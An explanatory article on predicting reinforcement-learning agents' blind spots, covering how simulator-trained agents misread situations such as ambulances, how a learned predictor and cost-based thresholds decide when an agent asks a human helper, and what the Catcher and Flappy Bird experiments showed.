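# Acting on predicted blind spots: asking for help, handing over control and avoiding risky states

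## What a blind-spot predictor tells a deployed agent

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, to act by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and gradually settles on the actions that bring the most reward. Because mistakes on a real road or in a real house can be harmful, engineers often train the agent in a simulator before deploying it. A blind spot is a situation in which the agent confidently does the wrong thing because its training left out something that matters. A blind-spot predictor is a second learned model that estimates which situations are blind spots. This estimate lets the agent ask a person what to do, give up control, or avoid the risky situation altogether.

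*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a self-driving car. The car learns to drive, turn and stop in a simulator that contains no ambulances or fire engines. When it meets an ambulance on a real road, it keeps driving without hesitation instead of pulling over, because it has not learned to distinguish an ambulance from ordinary traffic.

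This was a thought experiment in 2018, but in July 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to developers that it had documented driverless cars entering active emergency scenes, blocking the paths of ambulances, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares and traffic cones. It added that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". NHTSA gave no technical cause, so these incidents may or may not be blind spots in the strict sense defined below. A car can also detect an ambulance correctly and then plan badly.

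*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) argues that engineers cannot build a complete simulator, however much effort and data they put into it, because no one can list in advance every detail of an open environment that will matter. One of its examples is a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust. The problem appeared only once people who sleep on the floor owned the machine.

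### How an ambulance and a white car become one state

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that gives a numerical reward for taking an action in a state. For the car, a state might record its lane and its distance from each nearby vehicle. A policy assigns an action to every state, and training searches for the policy that produces the most reward over time.

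In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) treat the simulator as an MDP whose states are exactly the ones the agent can represent. The real world has more states, and an observation function maps each of them to something the agent can represent. Many real states map to the same observation, which researchers call perceptual aliasing. For example, the agent receives the same observation whether the vehicle alongside it is a big white car or an ambulance. The policy takes only that observation as input, so it returns the same action in both cases, even though the agent should keep driving at the speed limit beside the car but pull over and stop for the ambulance.

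More time in the simulator cannot fix this, because o always means a white car there and driving on really is the best response. Practice on real roads has a limit too, as long as the agent chooses each action from the current observation alone. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) point out in *Reinforcement Learning* that even the best fixed mapping from observations to actions can perform very poorly. In their example, an agent looking for a printer would need, on average, infinitely many steps to reach it.

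The agent's own confidence is no guide either. Some robots slow down when they are unsure of their surroundings, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that this works only if the agent's representation is good enough to produce sensible estimates of uncertainty. Novelty detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data, needs a feature that distinguishes the ambulance from a white car, and the agent lacks that feature. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) describes an agent that becomes aware of a state it had never conceived of when it reaches it, and adds that state to its list. A car that sees an ambulance as a white car never recognizes that it has reached a new state.

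Sometimes a blind spot comes from the agent's training, even though its sensors are adequate. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019), assumes an agent that can perceive the relevant features but learned to ignore them because they never affected its reward in simulation. Novelty detection can pick up differences between simulation and the real world in this case, but it would also flag irrelevant ones. For example, real trees and buildings may differ in colour from simulated ones, which has no bearing on how to drive.

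### What counts as a blind spot

The formal definition needs someone who sees the real state and can judge the agent's action in it. The papers call this judge an oracle; in practice it is usually the human helper, though it could be another machine with better or different sensors. Write A(s, a) = 0 if action a is acceptable in real state s, and A(s, a) = 1 if it is not. Write π(o) for the action that the policy learned in simulation prescribes for observation o. Then Ramakrishnan and colleagues count o as a blind spot, B(o) = 1, if

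there is at least one real state s, observed by the agent as o, for which A(s, π(o)) = 1.

Because the definition says "at least one", a single objection from the helper is enough to establish that o is a blind spot. No number of approvals can establish that o is safe, since the next real state behind the same observation may be the ambulance. MIT CSAIL's *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, a plain-language account of the work, describes a system that acts correctly nine times out of ten in what it perceives as a single situation. A majority vote would label that situation safe, even though it is a blind spot under the definition.

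Under this definition, whether a state is a blind spot also depends on the agent's policy and on the standard for acceptable actions. A car that pulled over for every large white vehicle would have no blind spot at the ambulance, though it might have one where it stops in traffic needlessly. In their experiments, the researchers counted an action as acceptable if its long-run value was within a chosen margin of the best action's value. A wider margin would therefore remove some blind spots even if conditions on the road stayed the same.

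The predictor estimates the probability that o is a blind spot, but an agent weighing the risk of an error against the burden of asking needs the probability that its action is wrong at this moment. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one large white vehicle in a thousand is an ambulance. A perfect predictor would give o a probability of 1, because o certainly is a blind spot, yet the chance that driving on is wrong at this moment is 0.001. The researchers use the two interchangeably. They want calibrated estimates (ones that match how often the predicted thing is true) so that the agent can weigh the likelihood of error against the burden of a query. Ramakrishnan, in the MIT CSAIL account, likewise describes the output as an answer to "How likely am I to make a mistake in this situation", which does not match the formal definition.

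In their 2019 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues avoid the gap, at least in theory, by defining a blind spot as a region of real states, not observations, in which the agent's action is worse than the best action by more than a set amount. Each real state is then judged separately. This approach assumes that the agent can perceive features that separate the bad states from the good ones.

### The predictor and the assumption it rests on

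The predictor consists of a classifier and a threshold. The classifier takes the agent's current observation and returns the probability that the observation is a blind spot. If the probability is above the threshold, the agent treats the observation as a blind spot; otherwise it carries on. Choosing the threshold is a separate problem.

To train the classifier, Ramakrishnan and colleagues collect labels from a helper who either corrects the agent as it acts or demonstrates the task while the agent compares its own intended actions with the helper's. The labels for a single observation often conflict, so a statistical procedure estimates how noisy they are and merges them into one label per observation. A random forest, a standard type of classifier, then learns from the merged labels, with extra copies of the blind-spot examples because they are rare.

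Most observations the agent meets after deployment will have no label, so the classifier must generalise. It can do so only if blind spots correlate with features the agent observes. The car has no feature for "ambulance", but it can register size and colour, and ambulances tend to be large and white. After a few objections from the helper, the classifier can learn that large white vehicles are risky, including on roads where no helper rode along.

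Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, made the same assumption earlier for image classifiers. In their example, a model is trained on pictures in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown, so it learns to go by colour and confidently labels a white dog a cat. Such errors are systematic, so they cluster, and finding one white dog shows where to look for more. But Lakkaraju and colleagues say that if the available features could not characterise such clusters, no learning algorithm would do better than blind search.

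Suppose emergency vehicles came in every size and colour, spread evenly over everything the car can observe. The classifier could memorise the particular observations at which a helper once objected, but for all others it could predict only the overall rate of blind spots. The agent would then have to ask for help nearly everywhere or nearly nowhere. A milder problem remains even when blind spots are concentrated in certain observations. The predictor can detect large white vehicles but cannot tell which are ambulances, so every delivery van that fits the description sets off a false alarm. More training data will not remove these alarms unless the agent gets a new feature.

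The published tests were not a hard test of the assumption. One of the two test games in the 2018 paper is Catcher, in which a paddle moves to catch falling fruit. The "real-world" version adds harmful fruit that looks the same to the agent as good fruit. But harmful fruit falls only on the right-hand side of the screen, and the agent sees where the fruit is, so the predictor could use position as a correlate. With labels from randomly chosen states and a strict judge, Ramakrishnan and colleagues report an F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed blind spots, of 0.994 out of 1 on unvisited states. The score fell below 0.5 with labels from demonstrations or corrections, which are the realistic ways of getting them. So even when a helpful correlate is available, what the predictor learns depends heavily on which states the helper labelled.

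### Why not simply retrain the policy?

Using a helper's feedback to improve the policy doesn't fully solve the problem, because the observation o needs two different actions and the policy can give only one action per observation. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2011) describes a small case in which two different states both look blue to the agent. Q-learning, a common training method that estimates the value of each action in each state, averages the rewards from both blue states. The agent ends up entering blue every time, and does worse than the best policy available from the same sensor readings.

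To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one in a thousand large white vehicles is an ambulance, and that the penalty is 1 for pulling over needlessly and 500 for failing to yield to an ambulance. The average penalty per encounter is then 0.5 for driving on and about 1 for pulling over, so the retrained car drives on, as it did before retraining. If the penalty for failing to yield is 5,000 instead, the average for driving on rises to 5, and the retrained car pulls over for every white van. Neither policy is good. If the car can instead ask a person who can see the flashing lights, at a penalty of 0.1 per question, it responds correctly to both vans and ambulances, with a lower average penalty than either policy.

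The core argument for predicting blind spots is that an agent may be able to recognise a dangerous region even if it can't represent the right behaviour inside it. The agent can learn that something is sometimes wrong at o, because that is a fact about o, but whether to pull over now depends on a distinction that only the helper can see.

The argument is weaker for the agent in the 2019 paper, which perceives the missing features once something draws attention to them. A policy that used those features could in principle learn to yield, but it has limited evidence to learn from. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume only a limited set of human demonstrations and no access to real-world rewards, and the demonstrators have blind spots of their own. Changing an agent's reward function can also introduce new risks, and Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that the exhaustive re-evaluation this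 calls for is expensive and probably means suspending the service.

Memory can also help an agent handle ambiguous states. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) describes two early approaches to perceptual aliasing. An algorithm from 1991 identified the ambiguous states and then avoided them, while work from 1992 gave the agent a short-term memory to resolve the ambiguity. Memory could help a car that registered a siren ten seconds ago, but not a car with no sensor that responds to sirens or flashing lights, because it would have nothing useful to remember.

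### What the agent can do with a warning

If the predicted probability is below the threshold, the agent follows its policy without help. It therefore also acts unsupervised in any blind spot the predictor has missed.

Above the threshold, the agent's mildest response is to ask for help and then go on acting. In the experiments of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, the answer is the right action for that one state, and the agent always takes it. Commercial systems give the machine more discretion. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote staff who respond to specific requests from the company's robotaxis with advice that the driving system may use or reject. In a reply published by the Office of Senator Markey, Aurora describes a similar arrangement for its driverless trucks. The truck requests human context for something like an unusual road closure and stays in control throughout.

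In a handover, the helper also acts in the agent's place, for one step or for much longer. This suits cases where a single answer would not be enough, but it depends more on the helper being competent and ready.

The agent can also plan ahead so that it seldom or never reaches its predicted blind spots. To do this, it needs a model of where each action leads and another way to do the job. People can impose avoidance from outside, without a learned predictor. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, 2026, and three more on November 9, none of which caused a collision or an injury. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide. All 4,488 recalled vehicles will stay off freeways until the company has a better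 remedy.

Finally, the agent can stop, but whether that is safe depends on the task. It probably is for a vacuum cleaner. In Flappy Bird, the other test game in the 2018 paper, the bird drops if the agent does nothing. A car that halts in its lane because it is unsure about the vehicle behind it may be blocking an ambulance.

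## Asking for the right action in a single state

In their 2018 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested an agent that asks for help and then carries on, and they extended the tests in 2020. At every step, their agent runs the same loop:

1. The agent receives an observation o and looks up π(o), the action its simulator policy prescribes.
2. The predictor returns the probability that o is a blind spot.
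3. If the probability is below the threshold, the agent takes π(o).
4. If it is above the threshold, the agent asks the helper, who sees the real state and replies with the best action in it. The agent takes that action.
5. The next observation arrives, and the agent goes back to following its policy.

Each answer covers only one step. The papers don't describe the agent learning from the answer, so the agent will ask again when it next meets the same observation. Pulling over for an ambulance takes many steps, and a car using this loop would have to ask during most of them. The query rate therefore counts every step at which the agent asks, even when several belong to the same incident.

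### Two games with a hidden feature

In Catcher, the agent sees only the paddle's horizontal position and the fruit's horizontal and vertical positions. It can move left, move right or stay still. In the simulator, the reward at each step is the width of the screen minus the horizontal distance between paddle and fruit, so it is highest directly under the fruit. For the bad fruit in the "real-world" version, the reward is the distance itself, so moving away earns more reward, and there is an extra penalty of 100 for being directly underneath. The agent can't tell good fruit from bad, so its policy steers it directly under the bad fruit, the worst possible position.

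A state in Flappy Bird consists of five numbers (the heights of the bird and of the upper and lower pipes, the bird's velocity, and the distance to the pipes), and the agent has two actions, flapping upwards or doing nothing. It earns 10 for passing a pipe, loses 10 for crashing, and earns 0.1 whenever it flies above a certain height. In simulation it learns to fly high and swoop down into the gap. In the real-world version, some pipes are copper and others steel, but the agent cannot see the difference. Copper pipes near the ground cause heavy wind, so the bird should approach them low. When it does, it earns the 0.1 for flying low, and it loses 100 if it flies high.

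The researchers simulated the helper instead of using people. They trained an agent in the real-world version of each game until they had the optimal Q-values. An action's optimal Q-value is the total reward the agent gets if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. For each state, they calculated how far every other action's Q-value fell below that of the best action. They then sorted all these shortfalls from smallest to largest and chose a percentile as the cutoff for acceptable actions.

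The lenient helper's cutoff was the 95th percentile in Catcher and the 70th in Flappy Bird. In Catcher, this meant it objected only to roughly the worst 5% of possible mistakes. The strict helper accepted only the best action. This difference affects the labels that train the predictor, but not the answers the agent gets after deployment, because both helpers answer with the best action.

The labels came from three kinds of session:

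- **Corrections.** The agent plays while the helper watches. The helper stops it at any unacceptable action and specifies another. Silence counts as approval.
- **Unreviewed demonstrations.** The helper plays, and the agent compares each move with the one it would have made. Every disagreement becomes an "unacceptable" label, even though the agent's own move may have been fine.
- **Reviewed demonstrations.** The helper plays, then goes back over each disagreement and judges whether the agent's move would have been acceptable.

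### How much asking helped in Flappy Bird

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared these agents with one that always asks and one that never does. The rewards and query rates below are theirs. The share of the gap closed is calculated here from their figures as the agent's reward minus the never-asking reward, divided by the always-asking reward minus the never-asking reward.

| Agent | Strict helper: reward | Query rate | Gap closed | Lenient helper: reward | Query rate | Gap closed |
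| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 100% | 12.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Never asks | −318.77 | 0% | 0% | −316.17 | 0% | 0% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | −151.15 | 25% | 51% | −373.46 | 5% | −17% |
| Unreviewed demonstrations | −197.84 | 20% | 36% | −186.46 | 23% | 39% |
| Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | 52% | −125.44 | 14% | 58% |

With a lenient helper, for example, the agent that always asks scored 328.83 points more than the agent that never asks. The agent trained on corrections achieved 58% of that gain (190.73 points) while asking at only 14% of steps.

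Corrections from the strict helper led to more questions and a slightly smaller gain. A likely reason, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues give for a similar pattern in Catcher, is that a strict helper interrupts whenever the agent departs from the best action. The agent therefore hardly leaves the path the helper would have taken, and the session yields much the same information as a demonstration. A lenient helper lets the agent stray until a mistake becomes serious, which produces labels for states the agent is likely to reach on its own.

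It's unclear how much of the 58% came from asking in the right places, because the papers report no agent that asks at random on 14% of steps, and such an agent would probably have gained something too. The rewards also include no penalty for asking, so the always-asking agent is bound to look best. And a reward of −125 is still very poor. Each crash subtracts only 10, so the agent was almost certainly still flying high at copper pipes.

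Small differences in the table may not mean much either. With a strict helper, reviewing the demonstrations should change nothing, because any action other than the best is unacceptable and reviewing removes none of the disagreements. Yet the reviewed version scored 47 points higher. The procedure for merging labels may explain part of the gap, because in the reviewed case it assumes that a safe observation never receives an objection. The rest may be chance, and the table gives no error bars.

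### Why reviewing the demonstrations backfired

With a lenient helper, reviewing produced an agent that did worse than one that never asked (−373 versus −316), even though reviewing removes wrong labels.

The problem starts in the first few states, where the helper demonstrates flying low towards a copper pipe but the agent would have flapped upwards. The lenient helper accepts the flap on review, so the state gets a "safe" label. After deployment, the agent therefore doesn't ask for help at the start. It climbs to heights the demonstrations never reached, where the predictor has no labels to learn from, and it rarely asks there either. Its query rate was 5%.

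The review was accurate by its own standard, the Q-value, which measures how good an action is if optimal play follows. One early flap does little harm if the bird then descends, but this agent flaps again. Each move can be acceptable on its own until the bird is in danger, and by then it has left the region the helper demonstrated.

The same thing could happen on a road if a demonstrator pulls over while an ambulance is still far behind. A reviewer might fairly say that driving on for another second would have been fine. The car would then have a "safe" label for the distant ambulance but no label for one right behind it.

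This explains why the agent did badly, but not why it did worse than an agent that never asked, since that agent also flies high. The papers don't explain the extra 57 points. Occasional help may have kept the bird in the air long enough to collect more penalties, or the difference may be noise, since it is not much larger than the unexplained 47 points in the strict case.

### Poor classifiers can make good agents

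In Catcher with a lenient helper, a predictor trained on unreviewed demonstrations had an F1 score of only 0.21 on states that appeared in the training data and 0.27 on other states. A predictor trained on corrections scored 0.64 and 0.52. But when deployed, the agent trained on unreviewed demonstrations earned more reward than the one trained on corrections. It also asked for help more often.

Its false alarms came at useful moments. When a bad fruit is far away, the helper would move further from it, while the agent would move closer. A lenient helper accepts one step closer, so flagging that state counts as a false alarm. But the flag makes the agent ask, the helper tells it to move away, and the agent never gets near the fruit.

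An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A paddle starts four columns from a bad fruit that will land in six steps, and the only unacceptable move is the one that would put the paddle directly underneath. A perfect predictor flags only the column next to the fruit. The agent moves in until it is one column away, asks, and steps back. It then resumes its old policy, moves in again, and asks again. Its distances after the six steps are 3, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, for a total reward of 11 with two questions. If the predictor instead flags every step, the agent moves steadily away, to distances of 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, for a total reward of 45 with six questions.

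The F1 score doesn't capture this because it treats every state as a separate test item. It doesn't reflect where a false alarm leads the agent next or how much harm a missed blind spot causes. Similarly, when Ramakrishnan and colleagues used imperfect demonstrators, the classifier improved but the deployed agent's reward fell, largely because of how they had set the threshold. They conclude that classifier performance shouldn't be the only measure.

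False alarms helped in Catcher because they came early in the agent's approach to danger and each answer moved it away. But they don't always help. In Flappy Bird with a lenient helper, the agent trained on unreviewed demonstrations asked for help on 23% of steps, compared with 14% for the agent trained on corrections, and still scored 61 points less.

### Corrections leave gaps near the danger

Training data from corrections contains no labels from the most dangerous states, because a good supervisor stops the agent before it reaches them. In Catcher, the agent trained on corrections did poorly when a run began close to a bad fruit. The predictor had no examples from that region, and the agent didn't ask for help in moving away.

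To measure the damage, Ramakrishnan and colleagues let the agent follow its simulator policy in the real-world version of Catcher with nobody stopping it, and recorded which actions were unacceptable. A predictor trained on these labels led to a much better agent. Collecting data this way on a road would be unsafe, and the researchers included the test only for comparison.

Their repair is to predict what would have happened if the helper had not stepped in:

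1. The agent collects corrections as usual, with the helper steering it away from danger.
2. From this data, the system estimates a transition model, which gives the probability of each next observation after each action.
3. Wherever the helper objected, the system uses the model to predict where the agent would have gone over the next few steps.
4. It adds an "unacceptable" label to each of those predicted observations and trains the predictor on the enlarged data.

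The researchers also suggest weakening the label as it travels further. In Catcher, the repaired agent performed about as well as the one trained on unsupervised play, without anyone having to let it near a bad fruit. In Flappy Bird, the repair brought the agent's reward closer to the reward from always asking for help.

Adding corrections to demonstrations also helped in both games. In Catcher, the researchers kept the number of demonstration labels at 250 and added more and more corrections, whose labels they carried forward in the same way. Both the classifier and the deployed agent improved considerably.

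The method can label safe states as unacceptable. Ramakrishnan and colleagues accept a few of these false alarms to make the agent more cautious. A harder problem is that the transition model must predict what happens in dangerous states after learning from corrected play, which by design contains few of them. That's easy in Catcher, where the paddle and fruit move the same way everywhere on the screen. A driving model would have to predict how traffic responds to a car that fails to yield, using recordings in which a supervisor always made it yield in time.

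### How far to carry a label

Ramakrishnan and colleagues carry labels "a few steps" forward. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) studied this distance more closely in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*. Their related method retrains the policy instead of a blind-spot predictor. When a person takes over, it predicts the states the agent would have reached by repeating its rejected action. It then trains the agent to prefer the person's action over its own in the first L of those states.

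They prove that the gap in performance between the human and the agent is, under certain assumptions, at most of the order of

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist.

ε is the remaining training error. δ_dist measures how much the states in the training data differ from those the agent visits. It shrinks as L grows, because the data then includes more of the agent's likely future. δ_pref measures the error from assuming the person's action would still be right several steps later, and it grows with L. The best value of L balances these two terms.

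In a driving simulator, the agent's success rate rose as L went from 2 to 4 and eventually fell as L increased further. Four steps are only 0.4 seconds of driving, so the prediction didn't have to be sophisticated. A simple model of the car's motion that treated all other traffic as stationary led to a 78% success rate, compared with 81% when the simulator itself made the predictions.

A blind-spot label could perhaps be reused in more states than Cai and colleagues' method allows, because it requires only that the agent's own action would be wrong in the later state. Their method also requires the person's earlier action to be right there.

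Labels can also be spread to earlier states, since the mistake that led to an intervention often came some time before it. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) tried marking all 30 steps before an intervention as bad, but this worked poorly. They suggest the reason is that such a window includes harmless states along with the ones that caused the problem.

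### What simulated helpers cannot show

The simulated helper objects as soon as an action falls too far short of the best one, but people don't seem to work this way. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks and recorded about 200,000 steps. They compared the value of the robot's action with that of the best action, and the ratio was nearly the same whether or not the person had intervened. The interventions differed in that the robot had stopped making progress over the preceding steps.

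This was a small study of tasks in which getting stuck is a common way to fail. People may react faster to a sudden danger, such as a car about to block an ambulance. But the study is evidence against the rule that Ramakrishnan and colleagues used to generate corrections.

The agent counts silence as approval, so if a person objects two seconds late, it records two seconds of approval for the actions that caused the problem. Zhu and colleagues had people supervise a car in a simple highway simulator and found that the supervisors sometimes reacted too late to prevent a crash. One established training method assumes that states far from any intervention are good. In the highway test, cars trained this way crashed or left the road in every run, compared with 34% of runs for a method that took the delays into account. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to this assumption, which leads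 the method to rate states too highly when people intervene late. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also expected delayed corrections to be a problem, but did not test them.

In the games, the helper always gives the best action, but Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections were worse than their full demonstrations. They also found that people sometimes followed a different plan from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot had learned to grasp it from the right. An agent that asks about one state at a time might then take the first step of the person's plan, return to its own, and do worse than if it had followed either plan throughout.

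Cai and colleagues tested the same seven interactive training methods with simulated experts and with real people (five students), a comparison few studies make. With people, all seven methods produced less successful agents and needed more steps of human control. Their own method reached 76% success with people and 80% with the simulated expert, even though the people were better drivers, succeeding in 95% of their own runs compared with 83% for the simulated expert. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, so simulated experts may be good enough for choosing between methods while making all of them look better than they would be in practice.

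These studies are about people teaching an agent. Two of the seven methods that Cai and colleagues compared let the agent request help by its own criteria, but only during training, and no expert was available when they tested the finished agents. The studies are therefore most directly relevant to the labels that train the predictor. Neither blind-spot paper measured how well people answer single questions from a deployed agent.

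The games also leave out the time a person would need to answer, since the simulated helper replies instantly however often the agent asks. If Flappy Bird ran at 30 steps a second, a query rate of 14% would mean about four questions a second, far more than a person could answer one at a time.

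## How sure the agent must be before it acts alone

The Flappy Bird agent asked for help at 14% of steps. Whether that is too often depends on how much of a burden each question is and how much harm a mistake does. Once an engineer has put a number on both, they can find the right threshold with a short calculation.

### The cost rule

The calculation needs four quantities:

- p, the probability that the action the agent would take now is unacceptable
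- L, the loss that an unacceptable action causes
- c, the cost of a query
- e, the probability that the helper's answer is itself unacceptable

If the agent acts alone, its expected cost is pL. If it asks, it pays c for certain and still loses L with probability e, so its expected cost is c + eL. Asking is cheaper when pL > c + eL. Dividing by L gives

p > e + c/L.

Suppose a mistake means a loss of 100, a question means a loss of 2, and the helper is wrong 1% of the time. The threshold is 0.01 + 2/100 = 0.03, so the agent should act alone only when it is at least 97% sure. Asking has an expected loss of 3. At p = 0.05, acting has an expected loss of 5, so the agent should ask. At p = 0.02, acting has an expected loss of 2, so it should act. A cutoff of 0.5, a common default for classifiers, would let the agent act with an expected loss of almost 50 when it could ask with an expected loss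 of 3.

A wrong decision close to the threshold does little damage. An agent that acts alone gives up 1 point on average at p = 0.04 and 47 points at p = 0.5. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) proves a similar result for a model that can pass a question to a second model. The damage from wrongly keeping a question or passing it on is proportional to the gap between the two models' chances of error.

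Whether the agent should ask depends on the helper's reliability as well as on c. If the helper is wrong as often as the agent, asking is pointless even when c is zero. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives the same rule for classifiers, which should defer to an expert when their expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than c. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the rule to experts whose reliability changes over time, using the expert's chance of being right at that moment. If a remote operator's error rate rises from 1% to 5% late in a shift, the threshold in the example rises from 0.03 to 0.07, and the agent should ask less often. The rule treats c as fixed, although c is higher when the operator is already overloaded.

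### Where the rule comes from

The idea goes back to machines that read printed characters and could reject a character when its classification was too uncertain. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for rejecting, and *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits that paper with the cost-based version. Chow's model assigns a cost to rejection but doesn't model what happens to the character afterwards, which amounts to assuming that the helper makes no errors (e = 0). The rule then becomes p > c/L, and the threshold in the example falls to 0.02.

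Chow also found a way to calculate the error rate without checking any answers. As a designer lowers the threshold, each newly refused character has a probability of error roughly equal to the threshold at that point. Adding up these probabilities gives the error rate. The paper (reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977) suggests testing a model's assumptions by comparing the trade-off it predicts with the one engineers measure.

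A deployed agent could use the same check. Suppose engineers lower its threshold from 0.03 to 0.02 and it asks 1,000 more questions a day. If its estimates of p are right, it would have made a mistake in 20 to 30 of those cases. If the helper's answers show that it would have made 100 mistakes, its estimates are too low.

Horvitz, who co-wrote the blind-spot papers nearly two decades later, applied the same reasoning to software that can ask its user a question in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). The paper describes LookOut, a program that read a Microsoft Outlook user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar without asking.

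With three options, there are two thresholds. Suppose, using invented values, that the right choice is worth 1, the wrong choice is worth 0, and asking is worth 0.8 whatever the user wants. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants it to act is below 0.2, ask if it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act if it is above 0.8. If the user is busy and a question is worth only 0.6, LookOut should ask only between 0.4 and 0.6. Horvitz let users set these values, or the thresholds themselves, and noted that the thresholds should change with the user's attention. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, so LookOut should be surer before opening one.

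### What the predictor's probability leaves out

The predictor supplies b, the probability that the observation is a blind spot, and not p. To get p, the agent also needs f, the share of visits to a blind spot in which the real state is one of the dangerous ones:

p = b × f.

If an observation has b = 0.9 and the dangerous variant occurs in 1 visit in 100, p is 0.009. This is well below 0.03, so the agent should act alone, even though the observation is very likely a blind spot. If the dangerous variant occurs in 1 visit in 10, p is 0.09 and the agent should ask. The break-even point is 1 visit in 30. An agent that used b instead of p in the cost rule would ask in both cases, and in the first it would accept an expected loss of 3 per visit to avoid an expected loss of 0.9.

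Under this rule, the agent should still drive on at a near-certain blind spot even if the dangerous variant is an ambulance and L is raised to 1,000. The threshold falls only to 0.012, because the helper is wrong 1% of the time and the rule assigns the same loss to the helper's mistakes as to the agent's. That assumption is doubtful here, since a helper who makes the car pull over for a delivery van does far less harm than a car that blocks an ambulance. If the loss from a helper's mistake is only 1, asking has an expected loss of 2.01 and acting alone an expected loss of 9, so the agent should ask. When the stakes are high, engineers need to set separate losses for the two kinds of mistake.

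The existing training method produces a rough estimate of f. When it merges the helper's labels, it estimates how often a blind spot receives an "unacceptable" label. If the helper is judging the agent's own actions, this rate is the average f across the blind spots in the training data. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use it only to clean up the labels. A single average is crude because f varies between blind spots. Ambulances, for example, are more common near a hospital. It would be more direct to train the classifier to predict the share of objections at each observation, so that its output estimates p.

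Using p also changes how much evidence the agent needs before it acts alone. The cost rule requires only that p be below 0.03, which 99 approvals in a row would establish with 95% confidence, whereas no number of approvals can rule out a blind spot. This assumes that the visits are independent and that the training roads resemble the ones the car will drive on. If the car moves from a quiet suburb to a hospital district, f may rise tenfold while b stays the same. A high b is therefore still a useful warning that the agent's record of safe visits may not apply in a new area.

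### Setting the threshold by the base rate

In their experiments, Ramakrishnan and colleagues set the threshold without using costs:

1. The procedure that merges the labels estimates the base rate, which is the share of observations that are blind spots.
2. The system holds back 30% of the training data.
3. It tries different thresholds and records the share of held-back observations that each one flags.
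4. It keeps the threshold at which this share matches the estimated base rate.

For example, with 1,000 held-back observations and an estimated base rate of 8%, the system flags the 80 with the highest predicted probabilities. It would flag the same 80 regardless of how serious a mistake would be, whether a dirty floor or a delayed ambulance.

The papers call this step calibration, but it only moves the cutoff. Calibration normally means that the probabilities are right, so that about 20% of the observations given a probability of 0.2 turn out to be blind spots. The classifier's raw probabilities are too high because its training data included extra copies of the blind-spot examples. If 5% of the original examples are blind spots and copying raises that to 50%, an ideal classifier's odds go up by a factor of 19, so it gives a probability of 0.5 to an observation whose true probability is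 0.05. An engineer would have to correct the probabilities for this increase before using the cost rule.

Base-rate matching failed when Ramakrishnan and colleagues replaced the perfect demonstrators in Catcher with imperfect ones, who picked at random among the acceptable actions. The deployed agent's reward fell from about 45 to about −10, even though the classifier became much better at telling blind spots from safe observations. Its area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen blind spot higher than a randomly chosen safe observation, rose from 0.6 to 0.96 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

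The researchers also varied how well the agent had learned the simulator. All the agents in this table had 50,000 labels:

| Demonstrator | Agent's training in the simulator | Accuracy of merged labels | Query rate | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | Complete | 48% | 29% | 44.9 |
| Imperfect | Complete | 93% | 15% | −9.7 |
| Perfect | Cut short | 39% | 51% | 53.9 |
| Imperfect | Cut short | 94% | 9% | 17.7 |

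For both kinds of agent, imperfect demonstrators led to much better labels, fewer questions and a lower reward. The agents whose training was cut short also had an advantage unrelated to asking, because they were worse at getting under the fruit, which helps when the fruit is bad.

With a perfect demonstrator, the procedure counted many safe observations as blind spots, which raised the estimated base rate and made the agent cautious. This happened because the procedure has no correct answers to learn from, and it separated the observations with no disagreement from all the rest. A perfect demonstrator and a fully trained agent always agree on the left side of the screen, where all the fruit is good, but on the right they sometimes disagree even where the agent's action is acceptable. Imperfect demonstrators disagree with the agent everywhere, but more often at blind spots, so the procedure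 could find the real boundary between safe observations and blind spots. However, with them it underestimated the base rate, and the system set the threshold too high.

Collecting more labels made this worse, because the procedure settled more firmly on the low estimate. When the researchers supplied the true base rate, the agent trained on imperfect demonstrations earned much more than the one trained on perfect demonstrations. The true rate would be unknown in a real deployment, so they also tried using a third of the labels on perfect demonstrations to estimate the base rate and the rest on imperfect ones to train the classifier. This worked much better than imperfect demonstrations alone, but it relies on the overestimate that perfect demonstrations produce, which may be the wrong size for another task.

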